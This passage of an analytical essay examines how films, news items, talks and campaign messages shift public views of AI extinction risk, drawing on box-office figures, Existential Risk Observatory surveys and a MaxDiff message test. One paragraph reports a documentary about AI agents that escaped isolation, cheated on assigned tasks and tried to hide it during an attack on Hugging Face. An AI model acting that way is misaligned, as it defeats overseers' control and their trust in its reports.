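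For *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), Markus Appel and Tobias Richter gave 81 people either a story containing false claims about the real world or a control story. The false claims persuaded readers, and did so more after two weeks than immediately. Readers were less certain of their beliefs just after the story, but their certainty had recovered by the second test. People at the Norwich cinema came out of *The Day After Tomorrow* more worried but less convinced, and some of that doubt may also have worn off. But Appel and Richter's study was small, and its false claims concerned ordinary matters that readers had little reason to question.

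A story can also change political attitudes even when it clearly isn't set in the present day. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris found that participants shown material from dystopian series such as *The Hunger Games* were about 8 percentage points more likely than a control group to say that radical acts such as armed rebellion could be justified. They could apply a general lesson about bad governments, which they already knew existed, without believing in the story's world. Viewers of a film about AI takeover have to believe more, because its lesson depends on the machine being possible.

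All of this makes me doubt that the science fiction genre itself stops people from learning. A narrower version of the "it looks like science fiction" objection still holds, because viewers will take a lesson from fiction when it fits something they already think is real. In most years since 1968, an AI that could outwit its makers did not fit anything they thought was real.

In June 1983, Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer that then nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether something like that could really happen. A week later, the general told him the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed the first presidential directive on computer security. The government had acted on the danger of someone breaking into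 a military computer, but not on the film's other danger, a computer that cannot tell a game from a war.

Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David in 2023. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the film gave Biden more to worry about. Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. There is little reason to give the film much credit for the order, since his staff had been working on AI policy for months and AI companies' own warnings had been public since May.

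### Two short films made to persuade

*Slaughterbots* (2017) runs for about eight minutes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, made it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. It opens at a product launch, where a chief executive shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge, and has it kill a dummy. News reports follow of unknown attackers using swarms of these drones against politicians and student activists. Russell then appears as himself and tells viewers that the drones only combine and shrink technologies that already exist.

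The Institute released the film in November 2017, as diplomats met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, and campaigners showed it there. It soon had more than two million views online. Scharre replied in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the elements of the story were plausible individually but not together, because governments had little reason to mass-produce such drones for killing civilians and people would find defences. Russell and his colleagues answered him in the same magazine. Campaigners should arguably welcome this kind of argument about batteries and nets, because it means critics took the film seriously enough to check its engineering.

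*Slaughterbots* was easier to make convincing than most AI films because viewers could already buy small drones, their phones already recognised faces, and the villains were human. The film is about misuse, so a viewer could accept everything in it without thinking that people might lose control of AI.

There seems to be no survey of the film's viewers before and after they watched it, but the polling company Ipsos asked the public about autonomous weapons before and after its release. In January 2017, 56% of respondents in 23 countries opposed their use, and in late 2018, 61% did in 26 countries. Some of the difference could come from the change of countries. The film cannot account for much of the rest, because even if each of its two million views came from a different person who changed sides, those people would be a tiny fraction of the adults in those countries. Newspapers also covered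 many other events between the two polls, including the protest by Google employees against the company's work for the Pentagon.

Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom* (2024) responds to the objection that AI risk is science fiction. The 27-minute film follows a group of television writers who learn that their next season's villain must be an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. As they try to work out a plot that makes sense, a newcomer who has studied machine learning keeps telling them why their ideas for beating it would fail. Viewers hear the usual objections from people who want a good story and have no stake in the answer. The film won the $20,000 grand prize in a Future of Life Institute contest for creative work about superintelligence.

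The film has had about 507,000 views on YouTube. A rough way to compare that with other films is to count *viewer-minutes*, where one viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one viewer. If the average viewer watched a third of it, the total is

507,000 × 27 × 1/3 ≈ 4.6 million viewer-minutes,

or the equivalent of 169,000 people watching to the end. Divided by the prize, that comes to 228 viewer-minutes per dollar, which looks cheap. But the prize is not the budget. Shepherd seems to have spent less than $20,000 in cash, and nobody has put a price on the time that she gave to it.

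The one-third is also a guess, and the same average could come from very different viewing patterns. A sizeable audience saw the whole argument if a third of viewers finished the film and the rest left at once, but nobody got past the set-up if everyone left after nine minutes. Shepherd could look up which is closer to the truth, but not how many viewers were new to the idea. Because the film won a prize in a contest about superintelligence, many of its first viewers were presumably people who follow the subject. Some people who work on AI safety have a hunch, which would be cheap to test, that fiction like this changes minds faster than an ordinary explainer of the same length.

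### The AI Doc

The largest attempt so far to put the argument in cinemas is the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which Focus Features, a division of Universal, released in the United States on March 27, 2026. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell, and the producers include Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang from *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) reports that Roher at first turned the project down, using an expletive, and that the producers told him he had to do it.

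Roher was about to become a father, and he asks his interviewees whether this is a good time to have a child. His team spoke to roughly 140 people beforehand, and he interviewed more than 40 on camera, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg declined. Jokes and animation break up the interviews. Roher also covers harms that have already happened, such as suicides after conversations with chatbots and fake sexual images.

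According to Muldowney and Bender's *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (2026), the filmmaker in *The AI Doc* first talks to people who expect catastrophe and comes away convinced. His wife tells him she needs him to find some hope, so he talks to the optimists, then does more interviews to work out where he stands between the two. He ends as an "apocaloptimist", which Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* explains as someone who takes the dangers seriously but thinks people can still decide where AI goes. Engadget's reviewer thought the film was for people who use ChatGPT occasionally and don't know why anyone objects to it.

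Most critics liked the film. Rotten Tomatoes, which collects reviews, gives it 89% from 53 critics and 87% from a little over 100 verified audience ratings. The critics' figure is the share of reviews that were favourable, so a lukewarm recommendation counts as much as a rave. The audience figure comes from people who chose to see the film and rate it. In the audience comments, one viewer was still "pretty sure there is nothing to fear about AI" after watching all 104 minutes. Another wrote that he was worried about the future, though he may have been worried before he saw the film.

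The harshest criticism came from Emily Bender, a linguist who appears in the film and thinks that talk of superintelligence distracts from what companies are doing now. She agreed to an interview because she expected Roher to help his audience make sense of the debate. She and Decca Muldowney call the film a vehicle for hype and say its predictions of doom and of paradise both make the technology look more powerful than it is. Panellists at a screening at Dartmouth College in May made similar criticisms, according to Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices*. They thought the film fed an anxiety that helps AI companies attract investment, and they wanted more on present harms. Engadget's reviewer would have liked to hear more from Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher with similar views who appears briefly.

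The balance of *The AI Doc* affects what a newcomer would learn from it. Silverstein observes that Roher and Tyrell do not judge between the two sides. One interviewee calls AI "the last mistake humans will ever get to make", and another says there has never been a better time to have a child. In a meta-analysis of persuasion experiments, Daniel O'Keefe (1999) found that messages which raise and rebut the other side's arguments persuade better than messages which ignore them, while messages which raise those arguments without rebutting them persuade worse. By that standard, the film is poorly suited to convincing people that extinction is a real possibility. It may be better at persuading them that the question is open and that serious people disagree about it. Many people don't know this, and it seems closer to what Roher wanted to convey.

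### A small audience in cinemas

The Numbers' *The AI Doc* puts the American gross at $1,271,825, of which $646,020 came in the opening weekend. Takings fell by 61% the next weekend, and the run ended after two weeks. If an average ticket cost about $12, the number of admissions was

1,271,825 / 12 ≈ 106,000.

At an average price of $10, the film would have sold 127,000 tickets, and at $14 it would have sold 91,000. On any of these estimates, about one American adult in 2,000 to 3,000 bought a ticket, whereas *The Day After* drew at least 80 million people in one evening. The film opened in 786 cinemas, which each sold an average of about 23 tickets a day on the opening weekend, or five or six per showing if there were four showings a day.

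AV Club's *You Can See Everything is making box office history* (2026), which covers a rare exception, explains that documentaries have struggled in cinemas lately. *An Inconvenient Truth* took about $24 million in America in 2006. At that year's average ticket price of $6.55, this equals 3.7 million admissions, about 35 times as many as for *The AI Doc*. Jacobsen's study of carbon offsets therefore drew on a far larger audience.

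The trailer had a reported 5.8 million views by April 2026, or about 55 for every ticket sold. It would be wrong to read this as a conversion rate of 2%. Studios pay to place trailers in front of other videos, and some people who saw this one may have waited to watch the film at home. Measured in time, the gap between the trailer and the film disappears:

| | Count | Length in minutes | Share watched (assumed) | Viewer-minutes |
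|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Writing Doom* on YouTube | 507,000 views | 27 | one third | 4.6 million |
| *The AI Doc*, trailer | 5.8 million views | 2.35 | all | 13.6 million |
| *The AI Doc*, US cinemas | 106,000 tickets | 104 | all | 11.0 million |

The trailer's figure is an upper bound because many people skip trailers, and the true total is probably below the one for cinemas. A minute in the cinema was also worth more, since people there heard the whole argument, while people who saw the trailer learned only that there is a film about AI and that some of the people in it look upset. The quality-adjusted viewer-minute is meant to correct for such differences by weighting each minute.

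### At home

The film became available to rent on April 14 and reached the streaming service Peacock on May 15, according to When to Stream's *THE AI DOC* (2026). Rental shops and Peacock seldom publish viewing figures for individual films, but Netflix, which added the film on September 15, publishes a weekly top ten.

The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group whose founders appear in *The AI Doc*, welcomed the film's arrival on Netflix. "Hundreds of millions of people can now see The AI Doc conveniently", it wrote in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026). But the film was not among the ten most-watched English-language films in Netflix's global chart for September 14 to 20, which The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026) reproduces. *Shrek* was tenth that week with 2.2 million views. *The AI Doc* was also outside the top ten the following week, when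 the tenth film had 2.5 million views.

*The AI Doc*'s absence from the chart only sets an upper limit on its Netflix audience. The film could have had a million views in its first week, nearly ten times its American cinema audience, without making the chart. The chart is also global, so a film that Netflix can show only in some countries is less likely to make it. Still, the comparison with popular documentaries is sobering. People looking for a documentary on Netflix mostly want true crime, and *Most Watched Documentaries on Netflix in 2026 So Far* (What's on Netflix, 2026) gives 35.5 million views to a film about the kidnapping of Elizabeth Smart.

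A month later, on October 12, Netflix released *AI Gone Wild*, an episode of its quick-turnaround series *Instadocs*. It reconstructs the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Netflix's article *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents' Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026), the intruders were AI agents that OpenAI researchers had created and isolated from the internet. The agents escaped, worked together to cheat on their assigned tasks, and tried to hide what they had done. The episode had 5.1 million views in its first week and ranked third on Netflix's English-language television list, according to The Futon Critic.

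That is more than twice the most *The AI Doc* could have had in its first week. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the film, because Netflix made the episode and could promote it everywhere, while Roher's film had already been available elsewhere for five months. A shorter programme also needs fewer hours of watching per Netflix view. But the subject probably helped too. *AI Gone Wild* has a crime, a victim and culprits, and viewers had seen the story in the news.

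The episode is also open to the science-fiction objection, even though its events happened and an investigator from METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, appears in it to discuss them. The producers gave the agents AI-generated voices and let the audience hear them debate and plan, as a screenwriter would have done. A viewer who has learned to dismiss scheming computers in films therefore has to be told that these ones are real. I would guess that a real case makes the idea more believable than another drama could, though nobody seems to have asked the episode's viewers.

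### Who came, and what they did next

Much of the later publicity for *The AI Doc* reached people who already follow public affairs. SLUG Magazine listed a Utah screening that autumn, in addition to the one at Dartmouth, and the state's public radio broadcast RadioWest's *Worried About AI?* (2026). *The AI Doc* (2026) from Democracy Now!, a left-wing news programme, is an interview with Roher and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. Roher said he was scared and was struggling to keep what he had learned separate from the rest of his life. Harris said the race between companies and countries would change once people feared a shared defeat more than they feared losing to each other. That would require a great many people to see the film or hear about it from someone who had.

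Viewers of *The AI Doc* could find more advice on what to do next than the filmgoers in Norwich had. The Center for Humane Technology offers them a discussion guide, seven principles for AI policy and a movement to join. In a September post, it asks them to tell five people and host a screening. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2026), which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, wrote a page for people who had just left the cinema with questions. Sign-up numbers from any of these would measure the film's effect better than its box-office gross, although they would include people who had already meant to sign up. At Dartmouth, a student who asked the panel for practical steps was told to build strong relationships with people, which is good advice but would not slow down an AI company.

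No published survey appears to have asked viewers of *The AI Doc* what they believed before and after seeing it. Ordinary opinion polls cannot measure the film's effect, because a national sample of 1,000 adults would contain, on average, fewer than one ticket buyer. Leiserowitz could compare viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* with everyone else because a tenth of the country had seen it. For a film this size, researchers would have to hand out questionnaires in cinema foyers, as Lowe and colleagues did, or run an experiment in which participants are assigned to watch the film. The experiment would take each participant an hour and three-quarters, and most researchers who have tested messages about AI extinction have used much shorter material.

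## Survey tests of news articles and video clips about AI extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a small Dutch nonprofit that tries to reduce existential risk by getting it into the news, has run the most direct tests of whether one article or video can introduce people to the idea of AI extinction. Its researchers ask paid survey participants to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. The participants then read or watch something about AI and make the list again. Anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" counts as aware of the risk, but "technology" is too vague to count.

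The question measures *unprompted awareness*, which means naming AI without being given it as an option. It undercounts people who find an AI takeover plausible but think three other disasters are more likely. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, suggest that some people may also think of AI but leave it out because they would feel silly writing it down. They asked 1,452 British adults nearly the same question, and 9% named AI. When the polling company YouGov offered a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17% of Britons picked AI.

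### Ten news items, fifty people each

Alexia Georgiadis ran the first round for the Observatory in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave each group of 50 a different item. Seven items were in English: a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, videos featuring Elon Musk and the YouTuber PewDiePie, and articles from CNBC, Salon, Vox and the Washington Post. The other three were Dutch newspaper articles, one from AD and two from Trouw.

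Only about 7% of the Americans surveyed named AI as an extinction risk before seeing an article or video, according to *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023). A commenter on the summary found this hard to believe because most people have seen or heard of *The Terminator*, but people can know the film's plot without naming AI as a real danger.

Afterwards, between 26% and 64% of each group (40% on average) either named AI for the first time or moved it up their list. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Georgiadis did not question the participants again.

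The 64% seems to belong to the CNN clip, which the Observatory later singled out as an outlier. If every item had a true rate of 40%, a group of 50 would usually score between 26% and 54%. The lowest score could therefore be due to chance, but 64% is hard to explain that way. One commenter credited Hawking's reputation, but another, Jakub Kraus, pointed out that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking and had unremarkable results. Kraus also noted that the last four and a half minutes of the six-minute clip are an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker and author, and wondered whether Barrat was just a good speaker. Nobody seems to have tested this by showing the interview on its own.

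Women's estimates of the probability rose by about 4.3 points more than men's, and estimates by people with a bachelor's degree rose by about 3 points more than those by people with other levels of education. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. But there were only three videos, one of them the CNN clip, and all the Dutch items were articles, so the comparison can't separate the effect of format from the effects of nationality and one unusually good interview.

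### What 52% for The Economist means

In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again in groups of 50. It also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Named AI or moved it up | Rise in average extinction estimate | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI "going rogue" | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
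| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article on an AI "godfather" | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video of a White House response | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

The first column shows the share of participants whose answer moved in the right direction, which was 52% for The Economist (26 people out of 50) and 30% for Fox News. This share can be larger than the rise in awareness, because some of these participants had already named AI and only moved it from third place to first. About 12% of participants named AI beforehand, or six people in a typical group, so at least 20 of the 26 people in The Economist's group must have been naming it for the first time. The true rise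 for The Economist is probably 40 percentage points or more, unless some people dropped AI from their lists. The Observatory counted anyone who did so as showing no effect, so an item could never get a negative score.

The Observatory suggests that trusted sources work better. More than 80% of participants had at least some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox groups. There are reasons to doubt this explanation. If seven equally effective items were each tested on 50 people, the best and worst would typically differ by about 19 points by chance alone, and these differed by 22. The Fox video also did about as well as The Economist on the extinction estimate. Peter Wildeford, commenting on the first round, warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, with 74% having voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Outside a survey, most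 people who see a Fox segment are Fox viewers, who presumably trust it more than these participants did.

Across the 14 English-language items, longer articles moved more people than shorter ones, and longer videos moved slightly more people than shorter ones. There were clear exceptions, such as the Washington Post article, which did much worse than a Salon article of about the same length. Participants in a forced-exposure study also can't leave, whereas a longer video on YouTube gives viewers more time to do so.

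Support for pausing AI development also rose. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, the share who said that AI labs should pause training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%. Support for a government ban if the labs did not pause quickly rose from 22% to 35%. Support for a voluntary pause was highest, at 54%, in the CNN and CNBC groups, whose interviews argued for one. The film *The Day After* recommended no policy, and opinion on policy did not change. The contrast suggests that arguing for a policy may help change opinion on it, although the Observatory asked its question within minutes and most of the researchers who studied the film waited longer.

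### The survey itself mentioned AI

Neither round had a comparison group that read about something else. This matters more than usual because participants had to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction before they saw the article or video. Some of them would probably have added AI to their second list of extinction causes even after reading about an unrelated topic, because they had already answered a question about it.

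Like the filmgoers in Norwich, they could also guess what the researchers hoped to find, and could write "AI" without having changed their minds. So the more notable result is that about 60% of people in the first round did not move AI up their lists, even with the subject fresh in their minds. Very few of them can have had it at the top already. Either they were not paying attention, or they understood the claim and still thought climate change, war and disease were likelier. These are very different problems for a communicator, and the lists don't show which one applies.

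Other researchers have since tested messages about AI extinction on larger samples. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, in work described by the University of Zurich, found that apocalyptic warnings did not make people less alert to the harms AI is causing now. Critics such as Emily Bender fear that such warnings do. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation that tested emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message mattered most for making people see a risk, but convincing them that regulation would work seemed to matter even more for winning their support for it.

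### How much is left after a month

Otto wrote, based on earlier research, that about half of such effects tend to persist. The best study of this question is *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018). The researchers recruited 3,571 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to read either nothing or one of five real libertarian opinion articles. The articles covered rail funding, climate scepticism, a flat tax, health care for veterans and the merits of Wall Street. Ekins and Kirby worked at the Cato Institute, whose scholars wrote four of the five articles, but the team had registered most of its analysis in advance.

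*Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* corrects some of the published numbers but leaves the conclusions unchanged. It reports that readers were on average 0.52 standard deviations closer to the writer's position than people who had read nothing. If half of the comparison group agreed with the writer, about 70% of the readers would. About half of the effect remained after 10 days, and it had hardly shrunk further after 30.

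Coppock and colleagues think an article brings certain considerations to the front of a reader's mind, an effect that wears off in days, and also supplies information, which lasts. If the same held for the Observatory's participants, their average extinction estimate would have settled about 3.4 points above where it began, instead of 6.8. The change in their lists would probably fade faster than the change in their estimates, because what people name when asked for three things depends heavily on what comes to mind first. But the effects could also last longer than those Coppock and colleagues found, because most Americans already had some view of Wall Street, and people learn more from an argument that is new to them. Nobody has resurveyed the Observatory's participants.

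However, Coppock and colleagues estimate that even a very successful article reaches only about 0.2% of American adults, so changing the minds of 10% of its readers would move national opinion by just 0.02 percentage points.

### From 7% to 34%

The Observatory has kept asking its question without showing people anything. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the full series for Americans. It reports 300 respondents per round, and for a sample of that size the 95% margin of error on the latest figure is

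1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 300) = 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points.

| Round | Named AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ± 2.9 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ± 3.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ± 4.0 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ± 4.8 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | ± 5.4 |

The first two figures are the "before" answers from the media tests. Each test surveyed 350 Americans, so the margins of error for these figures are slightly smaller than shown.

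Chance cannot explain a rise of 27 points, but the individual steps are less certain. The change from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, and the latest rise of 10 points has a margin of error of about 7 points. The Observatory also says in its headline that awareness is rising faster. Awareness rose by about 5 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025 and has risen at a rate of about 15 points a year since, but with samples this small, the difference between those rates could be chance. The post calls the conclusion that the rise is speeding up more speculative.

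Margins of error also assume that participants are a random sample of Americans, which they are not. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of around 800 Prolific users, 40% of whom had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. In that research, reported in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34% had used a chatbot to help them answer open-ended survey questions. A participant who asks a chatbot for three causes of human extinction may well get AI as one of them, and hardly anybody could have done this in December 2022. To produce the whole rise, about 29% of participants would have had to use a chatbot for this question, and every chatbot would have had to name AI. This seems unlikely when the question only asks for a list of three things, but chatbot use could account for a few points of the rise.

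Other polls give some idea of how reliable these percentages are. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave 1,128 Americans, weighted to match the population, a list of causes and let them choose up to three. 16% picked robots or AI. Four months later, 24% of the Observatory's participants named AI without a list. In Britain, by contrast, the open question had produced the lower number. YouGov's respondents chose about two causes each, while the Observatory asks for three, which would account for part of the gap. The rest may well be due to differences between Prolific users and the general population. The Observatory says much the same, and does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself.

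The direction of the trend in unprompted awareness is more believable than its level, but it is less clear that people have become more worried. In April 2023, when 12% named AI unprompted, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race when asked directly. In June 2025 the figure was 43%, up from 37% that March (YouGov, 2025). Prompted concern had therefore changed little in two years, while unprompted awareness was rising towards double its 2023 level. The most likely explanation is that the idea became easier to recall for people who would have found it worrying anyway. Concern has since grown among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned by September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives have stayed at about 45%. A sample with too many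 liberals would exaggerate the growth in concern.

People who name AI as a threat also don't necessarily consider it a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from about the time of the latest round, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% listed AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

### News coverage or the events it covered?

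The Observatory guesses that faster progress in AI and a summer of rogue AI incidents, along with the media attention they received, caused the latest rise. Five readings in under four years are too few to separate the effect of an event from the effect of its coverage. Almost nobody would have heard of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, if it had gone unreported.

The flat stretch of the series is more informative. The Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, just after the second round, and newspapers around the world covered it. The statement made almost word for word the claim that the Observatory's question is meant to detect. Yet by the following April awareness had risen by only 3 points, which may not be a real increase. The statement could have caused a jump that faded before anybody measured it, as the research on opinion articles would suggest.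 Awareness then climbed while people were using AI every day and reading about what it had done. This fits the view that repeated news about real systems keeps an idea in people's minds better than a single warning does, but it is a guess from a few data points. Asking the question every month, and asking people who name AI where they heard about it, would be a cheap way to check.

### An hour at Harvard

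National averages also don't show how people who already know the subject differ from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the two groups at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

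About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in a survey both before and after. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Had heard about the arguments before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
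|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Anyone trying to reach new audiences would hope for this pattern, but the groups are tiny. The middle ranges were 20 points wide, so nine people each moving up one box would produce the result in the first row. The fall among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when an hour with a specialist may have made some people feel they had known less than they thought. There was no comparison group here either, and one of the two researchers was the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring.

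The people in the first row were also not as new to the subject as a mass audience would be. Only one of the 89 had heard nothing at all about it. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and they arrived with estimates about as high as everyone else's in the hall. Georgiadis's participants, who had not chosen the subject, started at 13.5% and moved by 6.8 points after an article or a short video. The Harvard audience moved by 6.4 points after an hour. The comparison is loose because the questions and starting points differed, but it doesn't suggest that a longer and more expensive encounter moves people much further.

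## The Seismic Foundation's test of messages for different audiences

The Existential Risk Observatory measured how much a single article or video changed the views of people who saw it. A campaigner also has to decide what to say and whether to say the same thing to everybody. Feeds already show a 25-year-old programmer and a retired nurse different videos, so a campaign could give each a different reason to worry about AI.

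*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a November 2025 paper by Trippenbach and colleagues, makes the fullest case for doing this. It argues that warnings about extinction do badly with the public. Two of its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to make AI a bigger public issue. The others work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. All four accept that AI could cause human extinction, but they advise campaigning on jobs and children instead, and using the resulting pressure to get laws that also reduce the risk of extinction.

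### Worried, but about other things first

In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When asked about AI directly, 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their children might develop a romantic relationship with an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one more thing making life less secure, rather than as a separate issue.

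People don't seem to worry less about losing control of AI. The paper puts concern about that at around 60% in several polls, including Seismic's own, which is about the same as for jobs. The trouble is that this concern doesn't lead to much, and the best evidence for that is newer than the paper. Of the 27% of voters who expected extinction in the 2026 poll that Jain describes, nearly all (25% of voters) left AI out of their top two issues, and only about 2% put it there. Among voters who expect extinction, the share who treat AI as a top issue is roughly

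2 / 27 ≈ 7%,

compared with 6% of all voters. Rounding could put the true figure anywhere from 4% to 11%, but expecting extinction seems to make little difference to how people rank AI.

### Eighteen messages, four at a time

On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Three messages addressed each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

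They used *maximum difference scaling*, or MaxDiff, in which respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the most and the least compelling. Here is one such choice, with invented messages:

| Message | Choice | Points |
|---|---|---|
| AI could take your job | Most compelling | +1 |
| AI chatbots are harming children | | 0 |
| AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon | | 0 |
| AI could cause human extinction | Least compelling | −1 |

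These two picks settle five of the six possible pairs. The jobs message beats the other three, and the messages about children and weapons both beat the one about extinction. Only the order of children and weapons remains unknown. Each respondent answered 15 of these questions with randomly chosen messages, and so saw each message 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3 times on average. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is

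score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown.

This is easier for people than ranking 18 messages. It also stops them from calling everything important, as they often do when they rate messages one by one.

The scores are only relative. Every question adds one plus and one minus, so the average score is zero, and one message has to come last even if all 18 work. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages above could make the same picks as someone who wouldn't sign after reading any of them. The test also didn't measure whether anyone learned anything.

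Messages that divide people also score badly under this system. If 30% of the people who see a message pick it as most compelling and 40% pick it as least compelling, it scores −0.10. A bland message that 5% pick each way scores zero and ranks higher, even though six times as many people picked the first as most compelling. An organisation looking for a few thousand volunteers might well prefer the first message.

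### Jobs and children did best

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Respondents more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average of all. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the results section it was last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

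The test used only three messages for each theme, which is a small sample. One of the mental health messages, about an AI that "was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Someone might write a much better sentence about extinction than the three in the test, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could try only a small part of what is possible. However, they varied the style of the messages and found that theme mattered more.

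Inequality messages appealed most to people aged 25 to 34, and mental health messages to people aged 35 to 44. Trump voters and the oldest respondents responded best to warnings about weapons. But messages about jobs and children did better than the more abstract ones in every group, so the test gives only modest support for tailoring messages to each audience. A campaign limited to one message could talk about jobs to everyone.

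The youngest group's relative scores could be misread as showing that young people worry more about AI than older people do. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters, 41% of those aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Young adults may have ranked extinction higher simply because the messages about children meant less to them.

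The winning theme, jobs, may not get people to write to Congress. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Three explanations for the low score

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fail. They say they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

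One possible reason is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their existing worldview and push the reminder away. This doesn't fit the scores very well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people, did better. When the focus groups talked about children, they also repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The theory itself is in some doubt too, because 21 laboratories repeated one of its classic experiments in Many Labs 4 (2022) and found no effect, though some of its supporters dispute the analysis. Trippenbach and colleagues single out "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as a phrase likely to make people defensive. But when Kestin and Soares surveyed relative newcomers at the Harvard talk on the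 book of that name, none had lowered their estimate of the risk, though people who choose to attend are probably less defensive than most.

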